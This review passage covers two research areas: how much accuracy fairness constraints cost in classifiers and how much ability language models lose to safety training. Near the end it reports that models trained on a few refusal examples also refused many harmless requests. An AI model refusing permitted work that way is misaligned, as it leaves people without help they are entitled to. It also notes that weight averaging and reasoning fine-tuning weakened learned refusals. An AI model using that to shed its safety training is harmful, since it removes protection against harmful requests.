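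A fair comparison required two corrections. The first was to allow every method the same deviation from equality, since existing postprocessing software usually enforced exact equality and competing methods did not. Cruz and Hardt therefore worked out how to find the best thresholds for any permitted gap r.

For group s, let Fₛ be the false positive rate and Tₛ the recall. Raising the threshold lowers both and lowering it raises both, so the possible thresholds trace out a curve, called the ROC curve. Choosing between two thresholds at random reaches the points on the straight line between them. The best rule solves

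minimise p₀F + p₁(1 − T)

subject to |Fₐ − F_b| ≤ r and |Tₐ − T_b| ≤ r for every pair of groups a and b,

where F and T are the rates for the whole population, p₀ and p₁ are the shares of negative and positive labels, and each group's point must lie in the region that its ROC curve and lotteries allow. The objective adds up the two types of error. Everything in the problem is linear, which makes it a linear program, and standard software usually solves it in a few seconds.

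The second correction was for differences in the quality of the underlying models. Suppose an inprocessing method produces model B, which is fairer than an ordinary model A but less accurate. B may owe its position to the fairness method or simply to better or worse risk scores. Cruz and Hardt separated the two with a procedure they call unprocessing:

1. Take the risk scores of every trained model, including those trained to be fair.
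2. Ignore the fairness constraint and choose the thresholds for each group that give the highest accuracy on validation data.
3. Pick the model that is now the most accurate.
4. Postprocess this one model to meet each limit on the gap, in steps of one percentage point.
5. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on test data that played no part in these choices.

In every evaluation, postprocessing the most accurate model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, a fairness method had produced that model. The method had helped by producing better risk scores, and the developer could then set a separate threshold for each group to get any trade-off they wanted.

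Much of the accuracy loss in earlier comparisons came from the methods used rather than from the fairness constraints themselves. The clearest case is learned fair representations, a preprocessing method that re-encodes the data to hide group membership. It produced very fair models but greatly reduced their accuracy, a loss that postprocessing avoided.

In 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro proved a theorem that gives a reason to expect this result. If a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, postprocessing them is close to the best any method can do. Modern algorithms probably get close to those probabilities on large tables of census data. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge counterexamples, constructed by other researchers, in which postprocessing is far from optimal. They did not test images or text, and their margins of error were wide on the medical survey, which has only 49,075 records.

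The constraint is also harder to meet when it covers more groups. On the income task, the most accurate model had an equalized-odds gap of 38 points across four racial groups, but 16 points when Cruz and Hardt kept only the two largest. With two groups, the gap was below one point for predicting employment and changes of address. A one-point limit would not reduce accuracy on those tasks, so a study that tests only two groups on such data will conclude that fairness does not reduce accuracy, whatever method it uses.

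A method can also lose little accuracy because it has barely changed the original system. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested fairness methods on early-warning systems that outside vendors control. One method chose a single threshold for everyone by maximising a weighted sum of fairness and accuracy. When the weight on fairness was 0.7 or more, it chose a threshold near 0.50 and almost reproduced the original system. Another method trained a separate adjustment for each group but learned nearly the same decision boundary for all the large groups.

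### Why exact equality can require a lottery

The lender's model has recall of 80% in group A and 70% in group B, with a false positive rate of 20% in both. If the model predicts better for group A at every threshold, so that A's ROC curve lies above B's, no threshold for group A gives the same recall and false positive rate as any rule for group B, except approving everybody or nobody. In that case, exact equalized odds requires the lender to make worse decisions about group A than its scores allow.

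The lender can do this with a lottery that ignores the scores of a random sixth of group A and approves each of those applicants with a probability of 20%. Group A's recall falls to 5/6 × 80% + 1/6 × 20% = 70%, and its false positive rate stays at 20%. Both rates now match exactly across the groups, but the lender turns away six more people in group A who would have repaid, and nobody in group B is better off. Accuracy falls from 78% to 75%.

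Suppose instead that the limit is a five-point gap, and that a slightly stricter threshold for group A gives recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 15%. Both rates are now within five points of group B's, so the lender doesn't need a lottery. The lender makes one extra mistake among 200 applicants, and accuracy falls only to 77.5%. In an example from Cruz and Hardt's data, relaxing the constraint by 0.05 also removed the need for randomisation.

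### Bail decisions

The best-known claim of a large loss concerns pretrial detention in American courts. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) treats detention decisions as a trade-off between preventing violent crime and detaining fewer people. Detaining a defendant who would commit a violent crime with probability p is worth p − c, where c is the cost of one detention measured in crimes prevented. The best unconstrained rule detains everyone whose p is at least c, with the same threshold for all races.

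They prove that the best rule under demographic parity also uses thresholds, but a different one for each group. The same holds for predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates. In one of their illustrations, a court detains black defendants with a risk of at least 0.2 and white defendants with a risk of at least 0.1. The court would then detain a white defendant with a risk of 0.11 and release a black defendant with a risk of 0.19. Detaining the black defendant instead of the white one would prevent more crime with the same number of detentions, but the constraint forbids it.

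Using records from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effect of demographic parity in a court that detains 30% of defendants. Requiring equal detention rates across groups would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9%, compared with the unconstrained rule. About 17% of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom the unconstrained rule would have released.

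These results are compatible with the tiny losses that Rodolfa and colleagues found. The student programme in El Salvador selects about 3% of students, while the Florida court detains 30% of defendants. The court therefore has to move many more people across the threshold to close a gap, as Rodolfa and colleagues predicted for programmes with more places. The constraints also differ, because equal detention rates conflict with accurate prediction whenever recorded violent crime differs between groups, while equal recall doesn't have to. Finally, a 9% rise in crime is a relative change in a harm, so it can't be compared directly with a one-point change in precision.

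In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute the wider claim that fairness must reduce accuracy in this field, partly on the grounds that rearrest records reflect racial bias. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also point out that a single threshold is a kind of equality, since it holds every defendant to the same standard. On that view, the racial gap in detention is a reason to change something other than the threshold, for instance by offering defendants support after release.

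### The lowest possible cost

The case for an inherent cost is a mathematical one, and it doesn't depend on any particular algorithm. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, start, as Menon and Williamson did, from the probability η that a person's label is positive. Without a constraint, the threshold for approval is 1/2. If the model can use group membership and group 1 has the higher approval rate, the most accurate rule that narrows the gap in approval rates uses the thresholds

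group 1: η ≥ 1/2 + λ/(2π₁)

group 0: η ≥ 1/2 − λ/(2π₀),

where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population. The number λ is the multiplier, and so also the price of narrowing the gap.

With two groups of equal size and λ = 0.1, the thresholds become 0.6 and 0.4, and closing the gap by one more point lowers accuracy by 0.1 points. If each 0.01 step in probability between 0.4 and 0.6 contains 1% of each group, moving the thresholds from 0.5 to these values narrows the gap by 20 points and lowers accuracy by one point. The first 10 points of narrowing lower accuracy by only a quarter of a point, because accuracy is nearly flat around its optimum.

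This partly supports both sides. No training method can avoid losing some accuracy, but when many people are near the threshold, the first large improvements in fairness reduce accuracy very little.

The formula also gives a way to estimate the lowest possible error without training a fair model. Sharma and colleagues need only an estimate of η and the group for each person. They compute the thresholds for a given λ, calculate the resulting error and gap, and repeat for other values of λ to trace the curve. They tried this on simulated data, the Adult income dataset, and CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs each labelled by several people. For CIFAR-10H, the share of people who chose a label can stand in for η.

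The estimated error was lower than that of every trained fairness method in the comparison. Many of those methods fell well short of the best possible accuracy even when the fairness constraint was not binding, so the constraint did not cause all of their lost accuracy. But the estimate depends on how accurate the underlying probabilities are. For the Adult dataset, these came from logistic regression, a simple model that can miss patterns in the data, and a better model might produce a lower error curve.

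*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) derives the minimum error under demographic parity exactly, using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total change. Each group has its own distribution of scores, and the best fair classifier shifts them all to a common distribution in this way. The further apart the groups' distributions are, the larger the unavoidable loss of accuracy.

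### Measured losses of one to two points

Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, report accuracy losses on Adult and two other standard datasets, COMPAS and CelebA. COMPAS concerns reoffending by defendants in Florida. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict whether people labelled a face attractive. Chai and colleagues kept most of a trained neural network fixed and retrained its last layer with a separate adjustment for each group. The table gives averages over three runs. Their measure of equalized odds adds the gaps in the two error rates, while Cruz and Hardt use the larger gap.

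| Data and groups | Constraint | Gap before and after | Accuracy before and after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | Equalized odds | 38.9 → 1.0 | 65.6% → 63.9% | 1.7 points |
| Adult, sex | Equalized odds | 20.7 → 3.1 | 85.2% → 83.5% | 1.7 points |
| CelebA, sex | Equalized odds | 26.4 → 3.0 | 82.7% → 81.5% | 1.1 points |
| COMPAS, race | Demographic parity | 22.9 → 1.3 | 65.6% → 64.2% | 1.3 points |
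| Adult, sex | Demographic parity | 17.7 → 3.0 | 85.2% → 83.6% | 1.5 points |
| CelebA, sex | Demographic parity | 18.6 → 2.9 | 82.7% → 81.2% | 1.5 points |

These losses are larger than those in the four public programmes but still small for large reductions in the gaps. They are also only upper bounds, because the loss depends on the method. On COMPAS, an older postprocessing method that flips decisions at random lowered accuracy to 62.4% and left a gap of 7.3 points, so nearly half of its 3.2-point loss was avoidable. On a fourth dataset, which has only 1,885 records and three possible labels for drug use, imposing demographic parity lowered accuracy by 4.2 points.

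Exact equality probably lowers accuracy more than approximate equality does. Assuming that scores within each group follow bell curves of equal width, Chai and colleagues estimate that removing the equalized-odds gap completely would lower accuracy by 1.3 points on COMPAS, 2.9 on CelebA and 4.4 on Adult. If the estimate for Adult is right, closing the last three points of its gap lowers accuracy more than closing the first 17.

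Chai and colleagues also calculate a frontier for each dataset, and it is almost flat for equalized odds. They conclude that equalized odds has no inherent conflict with accuracy, but the calculation can't establish this because it doesn't check whether a real rule can produce the error rates it finds. It searches for any set of rates that satisfies the constraint, provided that accuracy in each group is no higher than ordinary training achieves. For the lender, it would find recall of 88% and a false positive rate of 32% in both groups, which leaves accuracy at 78%. If the lender's thresholds already give the highest possible accuracy in each group, a different pair of rates with the same accuracy would normally require better scores.

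The flat frontier therefore shows only that enforcing equalized odds may not reduce accuracy. The frontier for demographic parity is stronger evidence of a loss, because it falls noticeably as the limit tightens. If accuracy has to fall even in this optimistic calculation, it must also fall in real models.

Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, used an earlier calculation of this kind. They count the correct and incorrect decisions of each type in each group, and look for the most accurate set of counts that meets a fairness definition. On Adult, they report that equalized odds starts to reduce accuracy only when the fairness gap falls below 0.01. A gap of 0.01 can be much larger than one percentage point, because their formula multiplies each difference in rates by the sizes of the groups involved. With two equal groups, each with half positive labels, a 16-point difference in recall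 would count as 0.01 even before the method squares it. The result is therefore much weaker evidence that fairness causes little loss of accuracy than it would be if 0.01 meant one percentage point.

Their method is more useful for showing the effect of imposing several definitions at once. On two simulated datasets, requiring both equalized odds and demographic parity greatly reduced the best achievable accuracy. Chai and colleagues prove that this happens whenever base rates differ. If both groups have recall T and false positive rate F, a group with base rate α has an approval rate of αT + (1 − α)F. Two groups with different values of α can have the same approval rate only if T = F. The model then approves the same share of people who would repay as of people who would not, so its decisions contain no information about repayment.

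The best such model is no more accurate than a rule that gives everyone the more common label. Kim and colleagues report that accuracy drops by over 60%, which is impossible if they mean accuracy in the ordinary sense, because that rule satisfies both definitions and is right at least half the time. For the lender, whose applicants are evenly split, accuracy would fall from 78% to 50%.

### Images, text and language models

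Recent work on images supports Cruz and Hardt's point that an untuned baseline can distort the comparison. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) finds that carefully tuned ordinary training often does as well as specialised fairness methods. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) improved both accuracy and fairness, so the original models were some way below the frontier. Large models that handle both images and text still had gaps between groups, which choices in their early training sometimes widened.

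An average can also hide losses for particular classes. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) trained models to predict people's occupations from short biographies, with different weights on accuracy and on equal recall for men and women. With more weight on fairness, accuracy fell for nurses and surgeons. For physicians, recall for men rose, which narrowed the gap and raised accuracy. The results for psychologists and dentists did not change. A user who cares mainly about surgeons would therefore lose more accuracy than the average suggests.

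Postprocessing is useful for large language models because a company that uses another developer's model usually can't retrain it. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) extends the approach to closed models, with experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The theoretical case for postprocessing depends on scores close to the true probabilities, which a language model that answers in words doesn't automatically provide.

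For models that combine images and text, it can be unclear whether fairness constraints raise or lower accuracy. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) examines a method for making CLIP, a model that matches images with text, fairer across groups. It presents two sets of results for the method, with performance measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In one set, training for racial fairness raised AUC from 67.8% to 70.2% and cut the gap in selection rates from 15.4 points to 6.1. In the other, it lowered AUC from 70.1% to 66.3%, and the gap grew from 8.8 points to 11.8. The gaps varied by between two and seven points from run to run, so neither set is enough to determine the trade-off between fairness and accuracy for this model.

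## How much ability does a language model lose to alignment training?

Early studies of the alignment tax found modest losses, at least in large models. In 2025 researchers began training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, and reported that the models lost half of their reasoning accuracy. Later work recovered most of that accuracy by changing the training method.

### The first measurements

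*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) was the first study of the alignment tax. It tested modest interventions, such as a prompt that shows a model how a helpful, honest and harmless assistant behaves, and found that they did not reduce the performance of large models. A prompt leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so it is a much milder intervention than RLHF.

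*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT by applying RLHF to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The model's scores on several standard tests fell. On DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, its score dropped from 27.5 to 13.1. RLHF had rewarded answers that people liked, without specifically rewarding reading comprehension.

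To reduce the loss, Ouyang and colleagues mixed some of the original pretraining into RLHF, so that the model kept training on ordinary text. This raised the DROP score only to 15.2, recovering about 15% of the loss. Large gaps remained on DROP and some other tests, but they still described RLHF as a "low-tax alignment technique". They cared about the size of the tax because developers might not adopt a high-tax technique.

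Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the loss depended on model size. After RLHF, their smaller models did much worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no worked examples (zero-shot), and as well as before when it contained a few (few-shot). RLHF also made models that had already trained on code better at programming. Bai and colleagues called these gains "alignment bonuses".

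The zero-shot bonus probably arises mostly because the original model handles bare questions poorly. A model trained only to predict text may respond to one with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF trains it to answer, which raises its score even if it has learned nothing about the subject. The RLHF model's advantage disappeared when prompts included worked examples, which showed the original model what to do. For the larger models, then, RLHF seems to have neither added nor removed much underlying ability.

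Size can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3 is larger than any of these models and lost half its DROP score. Later evidence on size is also mixed. Sun and colleagues, whose safety training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was discussed earlier, repeated the supervised part on smaller models from the same family. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the 0.5-billion-parameter model lost 24% of its starting score, the 3-billion model lost 6%, and the 7-billion model lost 11%.

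### Averaging the model before and after RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked how a model's abilities changed during training. They taught OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions, and then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness by rejection sampling. In each round, the model writes several answers to every prompt, a reward model scores them, and the language model trains on the highest-scoring answer. As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Performance on common-sense question answering improved at first and then fell.

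They compared several ways to limit the damage, including stopping training early, penalising changes to the model's parameters or outputs, and restricting which changes training could make. All of them preserved more ability but also lowered the reward. Averaging the parameters of the models from before and after RLHF, a very simple method, gave the best trade-off curve and beat nearly every alternative.

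If a parameter was θ₀ before RLHF and θ afterwards, the averaged model uses

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ.

With α = 0.3, a parameter that RLHF moved from 2.0 to 3.0 becomes 2.3. Setting α to 0 restores the old model and setting it to 1 keeps the new one. A developer can get a trade-off curve from one training run by changing α, while a penalty requires a new run for each penalty weight.

Lin and colleagues suggest that averaging the two models may work because they rely on partly different features of the text, and the average can use both sets. This should help most in layers where the tasks need similar features, such as the lowest layers, which represent individual words. Averaging those layers raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. Their refined method uses a separate α for each of several blocks of layers. This improved the trade-off curve further, including on Mistral-7B, a larger open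 model.

They also tested InstructGPT's remedy of mixing pretraining text into RLHF training. With four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, this method still did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, probably because the text was only about 0.01% of the model's original pretraining data.

Averaging can undo safety training as well as its side effects. When Sun and colleagues averaged their safety-trained Qwen model with the original, the IFEval score rose from 51.9 to 60.4, but the score on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to harmful requests, fell from 95.5 to 73.4. They report only one averaged model for each training recipe, so a different α might have done better. Still, most of the recovered ability in this case probably came from loosening the safety constraint.

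### Reasoning models lose half their accuracy

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers often make them by training an ordinary model further on worked solutions, which tends to weaken its refusals. They then have to add safety training, which could reduce the reasoning ability the model has just gained.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this loss on s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned all its parameters on 1,000 harmful questions, using one of two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs every question with the same short passage of reasoning followed by a refusal. SafeChain, an existing dataset, contains long chains of thought about each request. The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader mathematics test (MATH-500),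 and the share of 1,000 unseen harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
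| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight GPUs. It almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions.

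Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems "unavoidable" when safety training follows reasoning training, but their own results give a reason to doubt this. When they trained the reasoning model LIMO32B on SafeChain, its GPQA accuracy fell by 8 points and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model was both safer and more accurate before the SafeChain training, so the whole loss of accuracy came from the training and none of it from the safety constraint.

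DirectRefusal may teach the model to cut its reasoning short as well as to refuse, because every example ends after a few lines of identical reasoning. A model that cuts its reasoning short on a competition problem will usually get it wrong. If this habit caused the drop in ability, a method that teaches refusal without it should avoid most of the drop.

### Changing less of the model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, suspected that full fine-tuning changes far more of a model than refusal requires. A language model stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called weight matrices, and full fine-tuning can alter every entry. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

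W′ = W + s·BA,

where s is a fixed scale, B is a matrix with only r columns, and A is a matrix with only r rows. The number r is the rank of the correction. At rank 1, the correction is a single column multiplied by a single row. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, rank-1 LoRA trains 10,000 numbers where full fine-tuning trains 25 million.

A low rank also limits which inputs the training can affect. A rank-1 correction responds to one direction in the model's internal vectors, and the layer processes an input at right angles to that direction as it did before. Since a single direction can control refusal, rank 1 might be enough to train it. Full fine-tuning on refusals was far less selective, changing most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions.

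Xue and Mirzasoleiman then trained three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the DirectRefusal data. Full fine-tuning made them safe but damaged their reasoning, as in the earlier study. Rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level in mathematics, science and programming. The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at programming and the 8-billion-parameter model slightly worse at AIME, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. Higher ranks gave little or no benefit, and updating only the middle 16 of the largest model's 48 layers worked nearly as well as updating all of them.

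They explain this with a simplified linear model that already performs one task and then learns another. Let C be the loss of a model that has completely forgotten the original task. Full fine-tuning on the new task raises the loss on the original one to at least C. With LoRA, that loss is at most about

C × Δ / D,

where Δ is the number of ranks beyond what the new task needs, and D is the intrinsic dimension of the original task, which is roughly the number of directions it uses. Suppose refusal needs one direction and the developer allows four, so Δ = 3. If the original ability is spread over 120 directions, the loss is at most 2.5% of C. If it uses only 15, the loss could reach 20%, and with three or fewer the bound offers no protection.

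The theory implies that LoRA should work less well when the ability to be preserved is simple. Xue and Mirzasoleiman assume that following instructions is simpler than reasoning, and they tested the idea on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that does not produce long reasoning. LoRA gave no good combination of safety and ability on this model. But they did not measure the dimension of either ability, and the model is also much smaller than the other three, so the failure could have another cause.

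Results on larger instruction-tuned models suggest that size isn't the only problem. With Sun and colleagues' two-stage recipe, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 29.4 on IFEval after LoRA and 51.9 after full fine-tuning. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with full fine-tuning and to 16.8 with LoRA. The LoRA models refused more harmful requests, so some of the extra loss may reflect a tighter constraint. In one setting, where Llama learned only from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning. LoRA's success with reasoning models therefore doesn't carry over reliably to other models.

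### Safety data in the model's own words

In the original safety-tax experiments, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only one point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, whose examples came from a related DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues guessed that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write anyway. The evidence is weak because the model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the small loss on GPQA could simply mean that the training changed the model very little.

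Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea directly. They had the model they were about to train rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. They kept the original wording where the new version was too long or contained comments about the rewriting task. Then they fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples exactly as before.

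The model was s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the one in the original study. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts. Training on DirectRefusal in its original wording raised safety to 99.5% but cut reasoning accuracy to 18.5%. With the rephrased data, safety was 96.3% and accuracy was 48.7%, so most of the loss disappeared but accuracy was still 9 points lower than before safety training.

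Xie and colleagues also varied how many of 600 training examples they rephrased. Accuracy was 29.0% when they rephrased none and 66.4% when they rephrased all. Models trained on rephrased data also wrote mathematical solutions that stayed closer to those of the original model. This is good evidence that the wording of the data caused much of the damage, since both versions train the model to refuse the same requests.

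Rephrasing DirectRefusal also replaces one fixed passage of reasoning with many different ones, and this variety may have contributed to the improvement in addition to the familiar wording. The improvement was much smaller on STAR-1, a dataset whose examples already reason through a safety policy, with accuracy rising only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

The remaining loss disappeared when they combined rephrased data with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen model to save memory. This model gave safe answers to 98.7% of harmful prompts and scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its score before safety training. With the original wording, QLoRA didn't change any of the three safety scores, which suggests the training had almost no effect. Xue and Mirzasoleiman had taught refusal with LoRA and the original wording, so the details of the training must matter too.

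A model may need very little of this data. Training on only ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, and ten from STAR-1 raised it to 98.2%. The models already seem able to recognize harmful requests, and the training mainly gets them to use that ability. But these lightly trained models also refused many harmless requests, a drawback that reasoning tests don't measure.

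### Keeping safety updates away from general ability

Several methods change the training updates rather than the data. Suppose that an update can move a model in two directions, one that has no effect on general ability and one that improves it. A safety update of (3, −1) moves the model 3 units in the neutral direction and 1 unit against ability. Replacing it with (3, 0) keeps most of the safety training and removes the part that reduces ability. In a model with billions of parameters, it is difficult to find the directions that matter for general ability.

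Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, look for them in the model's response to ordinary text. They run 1,000 examples of general knowledge, mathematics and code through the model and record the vectors that enter each weight matrix W. If K is the matrix of those vectors, the layer's output is WK. Safety training changes W to W + Δ, and the new output is

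(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK.

If ΔK = 0, the output on those examples stays the same. The changes Δ that satisfy this equation form the null space. In practice, general text uses nearly every direction at least slightly, so the method treats the least-used directions as unused and projects every safety update onto them.

The table compares the result with W-DOOR, an earlier safety-training method, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, so lower scores are better. Higher scores are better on the other three tests, which cover mathematics and instruction following.

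| Test | Before | W-DOOR | Null-space method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 13.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 41.9 | 15.0 | 19.5 |
| MATH | 74.8 | 37.2 | 75.1 |
| GSM8K | 81.7 | 57.9 | 82.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 94.4 | 76.0 | 94.3 |

W-DOOR and the null-space method both reduced harmful answers on HarmBench to 0.5%, but W-DOOR halved the MATH score, a loss of 38 points, while the null-space method left it intact. At this level of HarmBench safety, the entire loss was therefore due to the choice of method, though a researcher who had tried only W-DOOR might have attributed it to the safety requirement itself.

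The null-space method did nearly as well on Llama3-8B-Instruct, where the largest loss was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval and the other changes were about a point or less. But both models refused most harmful requests before this training began, so the method had much less to change than in a reasoning model that answers 60% of them. The trade-off also remained. When Niu and colleagues used more general text to define K, fewer directions were free, and the model kept more ability but became less safe.

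Sun and colleagues' modified recipe removes part of each safety update. To choose that part, they compute the direction of change that would most quickly worsen the model's performance on a small sample of general tasks. For each protected ability, 100 to 200 examples were enough, but these directions shift during training, so the method has to recompute them every few steps.

This protects only the abilities that the developer thinks to include, so one left out, such as translation, may be lost. When the sample covered helpfulness alone, the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 3.3 before training to 1.9. A sample about truthfulness brought it back to 3.2, but lowered the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 62.5 to 61.7. With both samples, the model scored 3.4 on SimpleQA and 63.4 on IFEval.

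The two-stage recipe also worked less well on Llama than on Qwen, where it had recovered nearly all the lost instruction following. With it, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct scored 57.7 on IFEval, compared with 43.3 after ordinary training, but this was still almost 10 points below its starting score. The model was somewhat less safe than the ordinarily trained version, scoring 94.5 on StrongREJECT rather than 99.9.

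*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these methods, removes a component only when it does harm. In the example above, it would change (3, −1) to (3, 0) but leave (3, 1) alone, because that update improves both safety and ability. It trains reasoning models by reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful requests, harmless requests, and mathematics and programming problems. A grader rewards the model for assessing whether a request is harmful, for keeping both its reasoning and its answer free of harmful content, and for offering useful alternatives when it refuses.

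On a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average ability score fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. On a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, safety rose from 65.8 to 94.3 and ability from 73.4 to 73.8. The smaller model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell by six points, but gains on other tests offset this in the average.

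The projection explains only a little of this success. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Even plain reinforcement learning with a single safety reward lowered average ability by less than 4 points, compared with the 31 points that Huang and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on fixed refusals. Training a model on its own answers may reduce its ability less than training it to copy someone else's, which would also fit the results with rephrased data.

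The extra training on mathematics and programming complicates the comparison. Sun, Liu and colleagues define the tax of a training step relative to a step on reasoning data alone, but they compare their finished models with the models they started from. If training on the reasoning problems alone would have raised the 14-billion-parameter model's ability by two points, the model ended up about a point and a half below where it would have been without safety training.

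### How much of the first reported tax was avoidable?

The table lists the cases where the same researchers tested a standard method and a better one on the same model. The first five rows, from Xie and colleagues, give average reasoning accuracy. The last two, from Sun and colleagues, give IFEval scores after the two-stage recipe. Sun and colleagues measured safety with StrongREJECT.

| Model and safety data | Ability before | After standard training | After better method | Loss recovered | Safety, standard and better |
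|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 (rephrased) | 77% | 99.5, 96.3 |
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 59.2 (rephrased, with QLoRA) | All | 99.5, 98.7 |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 (rephrased) | 58% | 98.4, 98.4 |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 (rephrased) | 20% | 98.4, 98.1 |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 (rephrased) | 61% | 97.0, 93.9 |
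| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 (projection) | 97% | 95.5, 97.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 (projection) | 60% | 99.9, 94.5 |

One version of s1.1-7B reached 98.7% safety with no loss of reasoning. Requiring 98% safety therefore did not measurably reduce reasoning on these tests, and every loss in the first four rows was method gap, including the STAR-1 loss, of which rephrasing alone recovered only a fifth. Different safety tests sometimes give conflicting results for these models, so this conclusion depends on the tests that Xie and colleagues averaged.

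The fifth row concerns s1.1-32B, the model with the first reported safety tax. Rephrasing recovered 61% of its loss, though the model became slightly less safe. If the same share applies to the 31 points that Huang and colleagues reported, about 19 were method gap and at most 12 were due to the constraint. The constraint probably accounts for fewer than 12, because Xie and colleagues tried rephrasing with QLoRA only on the smaller model, where it removed the loss entirely. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's results on three other reasoning models also suggest a lower figure.

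Some of the 31-point drop may not be reproducible. Xie and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. On the three tests that both studies used, average accuracy fell by 17 points instead of 31. The studies differed most on MATH-500, where the refusal-trained model scored 48.8% in the first and 74.4% in the second. Xie and colleagues also capped the length of answers, but a cap would normally lower scores. AIME has only 30 questions, so a few lucky answers can change its score by ten points.

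All the losses in the table are measured against the model before safety training, not the best model that the same effort could have produced. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to the second comparison because it trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without extra documents about AI systems behaving well. With these documents, which made up about 1% of the training text, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action.

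All the models then went through the same further training. Average accuracy on seven ability tests was 49% without the extra documents, 45% with them throughout pretraining, and 47% when the researchers added them only near the end. Each training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the researchers ran only one of each kind, and chance may explain part of these small differences. If the loss is real, it suggests that safety training can leave a model slightly less capable even when it doesn't erase an existing ability.

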